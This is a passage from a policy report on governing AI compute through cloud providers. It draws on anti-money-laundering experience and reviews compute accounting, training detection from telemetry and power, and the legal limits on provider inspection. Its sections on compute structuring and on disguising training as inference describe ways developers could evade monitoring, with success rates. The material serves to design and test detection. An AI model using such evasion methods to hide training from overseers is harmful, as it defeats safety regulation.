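A more serious weakness is that confiscated money is a poor measure of success. Pol's total doesn't count crimes that people decided not to commit, or convictions that bank records helped secure after a fraudster had spent the proceeds. *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the blog Moneyness, argues that bank controls act as a tax on crime by forcing criminals to use more expensive methods. That would be a benefit, but Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence that laundering has become more expensive.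 The system's defenders have not shown that it works, although Pol's ratio cannot prove that it fails. The argument remains unsettled largely because, as Pol also complains, governments never set a measurable target for reducing crime.

### How TD Bank failed

In October 2024 TD Bank, then the tenth largest bank in the United States, became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. The Justice Department's account, which the IRS republished as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), describes a compliance program that looked adequate on paper. Executives kept the bank's budget flat while its profits and risks grew. From 2014 until late 2022 the bank added no new scenarios to its monitoring software, even though it was introducing new services such as the payment app Zelle.

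The software also did not check whole types of transaction, including most checks. About $18.3 trillion in transactions, 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One network made large cash deposits and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its transactions. Other employees saw that something was wrong, and one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" (Fortune, 2024). Even after the bank decided to close certain accounts, it let more than $5 billion pass through them.

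TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties and agreed to three years under an independent monitor. Regulators also capped the bank's assets, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). The cap may hurt the bank more than the fines, since it limits growth for as long as it lasts.

The bank's own auditors and its federal regulators had repeatedly criticized its monitoring over the previous decade. It had the information and the power to stop the launderers, but doing so would have meant spending more on compliance and being willing to inconvenience customers. The bank failed to meet Kraakman's third condition, that the gatekeeper will reliably stop the misconduct.

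*Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), which summarizes a review by Nazzari and Reuter, reports that regulators have fined nearly every large American and western European bank for money laundering violations. Studies of these fines found that they had little effect on share prices, or even raised them. This may be because investors are relieved when a case ends, but the fines are a weak deterrent if they leave shareholders no worse off.

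### Defensive reporting and de-risking

A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a money launderer, but it risks very little by reporting an innocent customer, because federal law protects it from lawsuits over the report and the customer will probably never find out. The bank therefore has reason to report whenever it is in doubt. This defensive reporting makes the useful reports harder to find. According to Egan and Heim, regulators barely enforced the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

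It is hard to know how many of today's reports are defensive. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which kinds to stop sending. BuzzFeed News published an investigation based on leaked reports in 2020, and its sources said that nobody reads most reports. The investigation also described a loophole that usually lets a bank process a transaction it has reported as suspicious and earn the fee.

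Banks also avoid risk by dropping whole classes of customers because checking each one costs too much, a practice called de-risking. For example, a small shop that sends migrants' wages abroad may need extensive checks while paying the bank only modest fees, so the bank can close its account without suspecting it of anything. Banks in GAO's 2020 sample limited higher-risk activities to manage their costs, and Global Anticorruption Blog reports that financial institutions commonly cut ties with entire low-income countries. South Sudan, which cannot meet FATF's standards, has trouble obtaining international finance and has received less development aid as a result.

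These incentives encourage a bank to report its profitable customers but keep them, and to drop the unprofitable ones, so the customers who lose service are not necessarily the most dangerous.

### Operation Choke Point

De-risking becomes more controversial when officials appear to encourage it. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that served merchants suspected of consumer fraud. The department reasoned that a fraudulent merchant would go out of business if it could no longer take money from customers' bank accounts. It sent more than 50 subpoenas, and in January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to settle a case for $1.2 million.

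The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had separately published a list of merchant types it associated with high-risk payments. The list included frauds such as Ponzi schemes alongside legal businesses such as payday lenders and sellers of firearms and tobacco. In May 2014, Republican staff of the House oversight committee concluded that Operation Choke Point was meant to drive lawful businesses, especially payday lenders, out of the banking system. The Justice Department said the operation targeted fraud.

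Internal reviews in 2015 mostly supported the officials. The Justice Department's ethics office found no professional misconduct by its lawyers, and the FDIC's inspector general called that agency's role in the operation inconsequential. But the inspector general also found that the FDIC's list had led some bankers to think the regulator wanted them to avoid these merchants. The FDIC had already withdrawn the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017. In August 2025 President Trump cited the operation in an executive order that told bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to discourage banks from serving lawful customers.

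Whatever the officials intended, the list influenced banks because the FDIC also examined them. A cloud company that depends on BIS for export licenses might respond the same way to a list of AI-related warning signs. Constitutional limits on official pressure would be hard to apply if no official had asked the company to refuse a customer.

### US regulators propose lighter duties

In April 2026 FinCEN and other regulators proposed that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. Once a bank had set up an adequate program, regulators would generally take major enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. TD Bank's failures would surely still count as significant or systemic, but banks would have less reason to file reports just to avoid criticism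 over minor errors.

In August, FinCEN also made permanent its exemption of American companies from reporting who owns them. Banks must still ask corporate customers about ownership, but they can no longer use the federal ownership register to check most of the answers.

A further FinCEN proposal, published on November 17, would let banks stop collecting the same ownership information each time a company opens another account. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) calls this change welcome but other parts more controversial. The proposal would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it, and would stop banks from accepting the taxpayer numbers that people without Social Security numbers often use. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

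This proposal follows an executive order that linked unlawful immigration to financial risk. It is an example of how a government can use existing customer checks for a new purpose. Compute providers that collected owners' nationalities and home addresses for AI safety could face similar demands.

### Applying the lessons to compute

Egan and Heim's scheme has a counterpart for nearly every bank duty, but some work better for compute than others.

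| Bank duty | Compute provider's duty | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers and owners | Do the same for customers near a compute threshold | Yes, at low cost |
| Rate each customer's risk | Compare customers with a government "high-risk" profile | Better for foreign access than for unsafe AI development |
| Monitor transactions | Compare chip-hours with the stated purpose | Partly, since purpose is hard to verify |
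| Report large cash transactions | Report projects above a FLOP threshold | Yes, if the threshold is high and stays current |
| Report suspicious activity | Report high-risk customers or unexpected use | Only if the government defines what is suspicious |
| Keep suspicious activity reports secret | Avoid alerting the customer | For hidden customers, but rarely for known labs |
| Undergo examinations and pay fines | Undergo spot checks and pay fines | Yes, with TD Bank as a warning |

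Banking and cloud computing differ most in the number of customers. The technology newsletter Interconnected contrasts more than 4,000 American banks with a handful of important cloud companies. Regulators could examine those cloud companies much more closely, and under a high threshold they could read every report. Cost would hardly matter. The most expensive account check in GAO's sample averaged $44, and a check costing a thousand times as much would still be less than 0.1 percent of the estimated $50 million cost of training GPT-4.

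These advantages depend on a high threshold. A threshold as low as BIS's 12 million TPP could produce a flood of reports, as in banking. Smaller cloud companies would probably bear a heavier burden, as small banks do. Interconnected supports customer checks but warns that this uneven burden could strengthen the largest cloud companies.

A fixed FLOP threshold would also become outdated, as the $10,000 cash threshold has. More customers would exceed it as computing became cheaper, and better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models without reaching it. The Treasury has not adjusted its threshold in more than 50 years, which suggests that the law should require the regular reviews that Egan and Heim propose.

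Banks look for signs of crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking, which the police already know how to investigate. A cloud company that noticed an unusually large training run might be looking at lawful work, and even if the developer had skipped important safety tests, there might be no offense to report. The company's employees would have to guess what the government found worrying, and they would probably report too much or avoid the customer.

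In banking, suspicious activity reports are more useful than automatic reports on cash. For compute, automatic reports would probably be more useful. Reporting that a customer has passed a certain number of FLOP requires no judgment about motives, and it alerts the government to a project it may want to inspect. Suspicion would be a better basis for reports about shell companies, sanctioned buyers and false statements, where the law already defines the violation.

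Compute providers would also have more time to act than banks do. A criminal can empty a bank account in minutes. In fiscal year 2025, victims reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN emergency program, whose partners froze half of it. Training a frontier model usually takes weeks or months, so a provider could report its concerns, continue service while officials investigated, and still stop the work before the model was finished. If someone reads the report, a temporary loophole would therefore be less serious than it is in banking.

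De-risking would probably not affect the leading labs, because their business is too valuable to turn away. It would more likely hurt universities, small foreign companies and startups with complicated ownership. Since November, for example, a data center in Malaysia has had good reason to refuse a small company with Chinese investors, even if no rule forbids the sale, because investigating the company's owners might cost more than the contract is worth. A government could reduce de-risking by telling providers exactly which checks are sufficient.

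Banking also offers a useful model for sharing information. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets law enforcement agencies ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for particular suspects. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A similar system would let officials ask every large cloud company about a suspicious developer without collecting the companies' customer lists.

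Another provision lets banks share information with one another about suspected laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025. Congress could give compute providers the same permission, which would address the antitrust concern that Egan and Heim raised about comparing customers. Given the low percentage, permission alone may not lead to much sharing, though a few cloud companies should find it easier to cooperate than thousands of banks.

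Under a compute scheme, the government could also record from the start whether it already knew about each reported project, whether it contacted the developer and what it found. This would take little work because there would be only a few large projects to follow, and within a few years it would provide the kind of evidence that American officials still lack about bank reports.

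## What a provider can tell about a customer's computation

A cloud company can usually work out how much computing a large customer does, and roughly what kind, without reading the customer's code or data. The same records do not reveal whether the resulting model is safe. Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to learn what these companies collect:

- Billing records show which chips a customer reserved and for how long.
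- Measurements of the cluster show how much power the machines draw and how much data they send to one another. Providers use these to keep the equipment working.
- Hardware counters on each machine show how busy the chips and their memory are. Some providers record these too.
- Code, training data and model settings would reveal the most, but providers normally do not inspect or keep them.

A customer can hardly falsify the billing records, because the provider assigns the chips itself. The customer could change the other measurements by running its software differently, though this would probably slow the software down. Law or contract might not permit a provider to use some or all of these records for safety checks.

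### Counting a customer's FLOP

Heim and colleagues call the measurement of a customer's total computation "compute accounting". The simplest version needs only the billing records, the chip's rated speed and one assumption:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and the customer achieves 40 percent of that. The cluster then performs 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed it takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

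The provider knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but is less certain of their utilization, the share of peak speed they achieve. The same run would take 193 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 30 percent utilization and 116 days at 50 percent. Utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, so the customer could not reach 10^26 FLOP before day 58. If it trained with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast, the earliest date would be day 29. A law with a FLOP threshold therefore has to state how providers should count operations on numbers of different sizes.

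A provider can replace the assumed utilization with measurements. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the flow of data to and from a chip's memory gives another estimate. Power draw also helps, although Heim and colleagues caution that it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even an exact count covers all the customer's jobs, so it gives only an upper limit on the size of any one training run.

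That limit is informative for a customer that rents only enough chips for one large run, but almost useless for the biggest labs. Epoch AI's middle estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 implies that the company could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours at 40 percent utilization. Most of those operations might go into answering ChatGPT users. To check a claim about a particular training run, the provider also has to know which chips were training and when.

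Cloud providers' records would give regulators an independent check on the figures developers report. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all lacked such a check.

### One training run at four providers

Researchers have a name for splitting a project to stay below a threshold: compute structuring, after the bank customers who break up a large cash deposit to avoid a report. A developer could use four providers at once or one after another. If it divides the 145-day run equally and loses no efficiency, the providers see the following:

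| | One provider, whole run | Each of four, at the same time | Each of four, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Days | 145 | 145 | 36 |
| FLOP per second | 8 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^18 |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 17 million | 17 million |
| Total FLOP | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

If a developer splits a computation that meets the threshold evenly among four providers, each provider records only a quarter of the threshold. When the developer uses the providers in turn, each can still detect the computation by its speed, because few customers rent 20,000 connected chips even for a month. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track operations per second as well as total operations.

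When the four work at the same time, both numbers are lower, but the early warnings that Egan and Heim proposed would help. They are based on the chip's full rated speed, at which each provider would record 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP. All four would reach the 50 percent warning level after about 116 days. A regulator that received the four warnings could add them up if it knew that the accounts belonged to the same developer.

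*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using cloud companies' reports on large jobs to detect training runs that have been divided into parts. The proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training, and that they identify their customers and share these reports with one another or with a central body. It also assumes that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, since a slower developer would fall behind the field. To perform 10^26 operations in that time, the developer would need about 5,300 H100s at 40 percent utilization. Reporting would have to start well below that number to catch the separate parts of a divided run.

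Seferis and Fist's conclusion is reasonable if the assumptions hold, but the reporting system does not yet exist. They regard this as mainly a political and legal problem, especially across borders. They also assume that each provider can recognize training.

Engineering advances may make simultaneous splitting easier. Ordinary training requires very fast connections because the chips exchange results constantly, but newer methods let distant groups of chips work independently for longer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with one exchange every 38 minutes. Providers could look for large, regular transfers between customers' clusters, but these become harder to detect as exchanges become rarer. Seferis and Fist point out that early experiments used only a few dozen chips, and that nobody knew whether the methods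 would work efficiently at frontier scale.

### Telling training from other work

Identifying a job's type from outside measurements is called workload classification. It works because training uses chips differently from inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data, the software calculates how the model's weights should change, and the chips update the weights. Inference requires only the processing, which takes about half as much computing as calculating the changes. Chips that train together also pause to exchange results, often about once a second, which makes their power draw rise and fall regularly.

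Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to stand out because it kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular data traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A provider could use these signs to check a customer's stated purpose.

The evidence that providers could tell training from inference was thin at the time. The best-known classifiers used data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT and distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, which is a somewhat different task. Researchers had also run most of the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data center would have. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each false alarm triggered a report to a regulator.

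Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a test much closer to what a provider would need. Once a second, they recorded nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine models of Nvidia chip. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier using these readings distinguished training from other runs with 98.2 percent accuracy. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training.

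At that rate, a provider that took one sample from each of 1,000 customers who were not training anything would get about 31 false alarms. It could avoid most of them by checking only customers with thousands of chips, and it could ask those customers for an explanation before reporting anyone. A more serious limitation is that the largest machines in the test had eight chips, so the classifier has not been tested on a cluster of 20,000.

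### Customers who disguise their work

A developer can try to avoid a rule by disguising its training, for instance by slowing it down or mixing it with inference. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing such disguises and improving the classifier in response. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2 percent against disguises it had not seen before, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the person hiding the training had studied how an earlier version worked. Those hardest cases each involved a single chip. When the training used several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it, which is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands.

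These results assume that the readings are genuine. An ordinary cloud customer controls its own software but not the systems underneath, so the provider can trust its own counters. But when the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google and Meta, the company under inspection would operate the counters. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have an unusually strong incentive to report falsely.

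One remedy is for the inspector to use its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

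They then recorded four disguises and tested the classifier on each after training it on the other three. It caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed inference with small updates to a fraction of the model's weights, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power that accompanies each update raised detection to at least 98 percent.

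The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The same losses would lengthen the 145-day run to between 201 and 471 days. A lab with many users might lose less, because the inference it ran to hide its training could also answer real requests.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that learns the electrical pattern of the work a customer has declared and flags anything else, so the inspector does not have to anticipate every disguise. On one H200 running a small language model, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It also detected training that used capacity left over from inference.

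Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a 20,000-chip cluster would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. The provider would have to look for patterns across many chips and ignore isolated alarms. The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that a customer who secretly trained a model during that recording could blind the monitor without causing any visible fault.

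A probe on every chip would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in a whole facility's electricity supply. In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96 percent or more of undisguised training, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 to 267 percent more compute.

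A facility meter requires neither the developer's cooperation nor access to its machines. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-chip data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores another approach for machines that an inspector cannot trust, using delays in test computations as signs of how heavily other work is loading the chip.

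The published tests suggest that a provider could detect an outside customer who trained a large model while claiming to do something else, unless the customer paid heavily to hide it. They provide much less evidence about a determined company that owns its data centers.

### When training compute is a poor guide

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough sign of what a model can do. Under the EU AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Each quarter of the divided run above would exceed that threshold.

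But developers can also improve a model's performance by using more compute after training. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and combine the results. *Position* (Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a small model with four billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models this way. Software that lets a model use tools or work with copies of itself can also add capabilities, often cheaply.

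Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates how a threshold on training compute can miss a capable model. A capability that would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer used much more compute for each answer. The 20,000-chip cluster could finish the smaller training run in about 35 hours, and a provider that watched only for large runs would not report it.

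Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. A model attempts many tasks, and the software adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Goemans and colleagues note that later stages of development like this one have used more and more resources since late 2024. Much of the computing is inference, used to generate the attempts, with weight updates in between, so the job may be hard for a classifier to label. Regulators would also have to decide whether computing used for the attempts counts toward the training total, since a developer that left it out could report a much smaller run.

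A provider could also use the accounting formula for inference, but the result would be hard to interpret. A model may use an enormous amount of compute simply because it is popular, while one that a small group of users runs intensively to find security flaws could be far more dangerous and use much less.

Ansari treats training thresholds as a useful first screen but not sufficient regulation on their own, which seems right. A run of 10^26 FLOP still deserves attention because few developers can afford one and the resulting model may be unusually capable. But the absence of such a run is much weaker evidence of safety than it was when capability depended mainly on training.

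### What metering cannot show

Even perfect metering would leave out much of what a safety regulator wants to know.

| Question | What metering can show |
|---|---|
| How much compute did the customer use? | A reliable upper limit, or a closer estimate with hardware counters |
| Was the customer training a model? | Usually, but less reliably if the customer disguises the work |
| How much compute went into one model? | An estimate, if the provider can separate that run from other jobs |
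| What data did the model learn from? | Nothing |
| Which safety evaluations did the developer run? | Almost nothing, because an evaluation looks like other inference |
| What were the results? | Nothing |

A provider could therefore help enforce a rule requiring developers to report large training runs, but metering would be little use for enforcing a rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities. Two labs could have identical bills and power readings even if one had tested its model carefully and the other had not tested at all.

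Direct access to the customer's code and data would answer more of these questions, but Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable as a routine check. Customers would hand their most valuable secrets to companies that often compete with them in AI.

### Proving more without revealing the model

Confidential computing worried Egan and Heim because it hides a customer's work from the provider. The same technology could let the customer prove facts about that work. Suppose a regulator requires a particular test for dangerous capabilities. The process might go as follows:

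1. The developer loads the model and the test into a protected part of the hardware, which the provider cannot read.
2. The hardware computes a hash of each, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
3. It runs the test and produces an attestation containing the fingerprints and the score, signed with a secret key stored in the chip.
4. The provider or regulator checks the signature and learns the score without seeing the model.

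The developer could then produce a second attestation from the machines that serve its users. If the model's fingerprint matched the one in the first attestation, the regulator would know that the developer had released the version it tested.

Nvidia's H100 and many recent AMD and Intel processors have the necessary protected areas, and cloud companies increasingly offer these chips. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these methods for proving facts about AI models in commercial use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. An ordinary company would be less able to defeat the protections, so the technology may be good enough for domestic rules sooner than for a treaty.

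An attested score is also only as informative as the test that produced it. A developer could honestly prove that its model had passed a poor test, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

Verifiable records could show whether the customer has declared everything it ran. Scher and Thiergart describe a register in which a data center lists its jobs and the chip-hours each one used. An inspector reruns a sample of the jobs on trusted machines to see whether they produce the declared results. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a large hidden run. A data center with 100,000 H100s has about 347 million chip-hours in 145 days, and the 10^26 FLOP run would take a fifth of them. An inspector could therefore rule out that run even if several percent of the hours were unexplained.

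Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips keep occasional snapshots of their work for inspectors to examine. This would require controls built into the chips. The paper also proves that a developer cannot lower the chance of detection by spreading a forbidden run over more chips. With twice as many chips, each works on the run for half as long and is less likely to hold a snapshot of it, but an inspector who picks chips at random is twice as likely to pick one that took part, which makes up for the difference.

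*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design that works outside the chips. A device on every data connection between a data center and the outside world would send the inspector a hash of everything that passed through, and the operator would keep the original data. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the matching data against the declared work. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

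Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification for the device but have not built it. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Inspectors would also need a secure facility for rerunning the work, and guards or cameras to make sure no data left by another route. The device would make it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the data center or use it elsewhere without leaving a record, but it would not directly stop a company from training one there.

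Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed chip-based protections, network devices and power sensors. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but concluded that a determined government could probably get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology, and they can provide information about data and testing that no meter can measure.

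## When law and contract stop a provider from looking

A cloud company would have to open its customer's files to find out what data went into a model or whether the developer tested it. US law does little to prevent this, and the main obstacle is the company's contract with the customer. Federal privacy law matters more when the company wants to tell the government what it knows.

The rules depend on the kind of information. Account and billing records show who the customer is, what it rented and how it paid. Technical usage data are readings from the machines, such as power draw and network traffic. Customer content is whatever the customer stores or creates on the machines, including code, training data and model weights.

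| | Account and billing records | Technical usage data | Customer content |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the provider examine it? | Yes | Yes, to run the service; other uses depend on the contract | Usually only to run the service or obey the law |
| May the provider volunteer it to a US agency? | Only under an exception, such as the customer's consent | Only under the same exceptions | Only under a similar but separate list of exceptions |
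| What does a US agency need to demand it? | A subpoena for the basic facts | Usually a court order | Generally a warrant |

No general US law requires cloud providers to keep this information for a set time. An agency can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if it asks again, but the provider does not have to start collecting new ones. A scheme that relies on providers to keep records would need its own retention rule.

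### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, covers email and similar services. It also covers "remote computing", meaning storage or processing that a company sells to the public. Renting out AI chips fits that description well.

The Act makes it a crime to break into stored communications, but the text reprinted by the law firm Combs Waterkotte exempts conduct that the service provider authorizes. A cloud company that reads a customer's files may be breaching its contract, but it is probably not committing this crime.

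Disclosure is another matter. As PolicyRisk's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* summarizes the law, a provider may not knowingly share stored contents, or give customer records to a government agency, except in certain situations. The main exceptions for contents are:

- the customer consents;
- the provider needs to disclose them to run the service or protect its own rights or property;
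- the provider believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury;
- the provider came across them by accident and they appear to concern a crime, in which case it may tell the police.

These exceptions fit AI safety poorly. A training run that might produce a dangerous model in four months is hardly an emergency that requires disclosure "without delay". The exception for crimes doesn't help if skipping a safety test is legal. Consent looks more useful, since a provider could refuse to rent out thousands of chips unless the customer agreed to let it report the project.

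The Act restricts the disclosure of records only when the recipient is the government. Under the Act, Amazon could tell Google how many chip-hours a customer had used, but it could not volunteer the same figure to the Commerce Department. The Act therefore does not prevent the comparison of customer lists that Egan and Heim proposed, as long as a private body does the comparing. Antitrust law and the customers' contracts might still prevent it.

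An agency can obtain a customer's name, address, payment details and times of use with a subpoena. For most other records it needs a court order, based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation. These procedures suit investigations of particular suspects, but not a regulator that wants reports of every training run above 10^26 FLOP, including the lawful ones. Routine reporting would need new authority from Congress or the customer's consent.

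The protection may also have gaps. The bans apply only to companies that serve "the public" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, 2010), so they might not cover a machine built for one lab's exclusive use, like the one on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. A company that trains models on its own chips can disclose whatever it likes about itself. The ban on sharing a remote computing customer's content applies only if the provider has no authority to access it for other purposes, so a contract that let the provider inspect files for safety could weaken the customer's legal protection against disclosure.

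### When a company's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that searches on its own initiative, but courts may treat a company as the government's agent if officials required or strongly encouraged the search.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railroads' drug and alcohol tests of certain workers as government searches, even though federal rules permitted the tests without requiring them. The government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that it wanted access to the results, and the Court found this encouragement sufficient. It then upheld the tests as reasonable, given the danger to the public. "Voluntary" inspections of AI customers could become government searches in the same way, and a court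 might uphold them for the same reason.

The closest precedents for cloud companies concern images of child sexual abuse. Heim and colleagues cite laws on such images as an example of a duty to "detect and report". US law, however, requires a provider to report apparent abuse images it learns of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but expressly does not require it to search for them. Many companies search anyway, by comparing the hashes of customers' files with those of known images. Three appeals court decisions show why it matters whether the law requires the search.

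In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google's software had matched two files attached to a user's emails. The Sixth Circuit held that Google had acted as a private company because, although it had to report what it found, it had chosen to scan for its own reasons. The court also held that a detective could view the files without a warrant because the hash match made their contents virtually certain.

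In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. The Tenth Circuit held that the National Center was a government entity or agent, and that opening the email went beyond AOL's own search. A court could also treat a clearinghouse for cloud companies' reports as a government entity or agent if Congress gave it special powers, even if it were legally a private nonprofit.

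The Ninth Circuit disagreed with *Miller* in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had flagged four attachments, but no employee had looked at them before an investigator opened them without a warrant. The court ruled that the investigator needed one, because he learned more from seeing the images than Google had learned from the match.

A law that required providers to report any customer who passed a FLOP threshold would resemble the reporting duty in *Miller*, since providers already measure usage for billing. Requiring them to read large customers' training code would impose a duty to search, and courts would ask whether the search needed a warrant or was reasonable without one. An agency that received an automated alert about a suspicious file might also need a warrant before opening it, at least in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and Washington State.

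Customers have a weaker constitutional claim over billing records. In 1976, in an unrelated case also called *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of his account. In 2018 the Court declined to extend this reasoning to a person's phone location history, but records of a company's chip-hours look much more like bank records.

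The provider has rights of its own. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it. The Court allows broader inspections in closely regulated industries, but by then it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The government spot checks that Egan and Heim propose would probably need to give cloud companies a similar chance to object.

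### European law and foreign customers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. A "controller" decides why and how to use the data, and a "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. A cloud company is usually a processor for the personal data its customers store, and may use it only on their instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If the company opened a customer's training dataset on its own initiative to judge whether the model was safe, it would be choosing a new purpose for the personal data in it and would need its own legal basis as a controller.

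The cloud company is already a controller of account records, so it can keep what it needs for billing and its legal duties. But the GDPR recognizes only legal duties under EU or member state law, so a US reporting rule would not qualify by itself.

Heim and colleagues reply that the GDPR protects people and places fewer constraints on data about companies. They are right about most usage data, since the number of chip-hours a French lab used is not personal information. Their argument is weaker for the customer file that Egan and Heim proposed, which would contain the owners' birth dates, nationalities and home addresses. Company data have also gained protection since Heim and colleagues wrote. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to guard non-personal data held in the EU against access by foreign governments where that access would conflict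 with EU or national law.

Trade secrets are a separate concern, and they can include more than code and data. Even the timing of a large training run could help a rival guess when a new model will appear. EU trade secret law allows disclosure to the authorities when EU or national law requires it. That would protect a provider that reported to a European regulator, but one that reported to the US government would be in a weaker position.

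Many foreign customers already worry about US access. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data are stored abroad. Congress acknowledged in the law's findings that foreign law may prohibit disclosures that US law requires. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, points to France's security label for cloud services, whose rules effectively exclude American providers. It expected other governments to respond to US reports on foreign AI projects in the same way.

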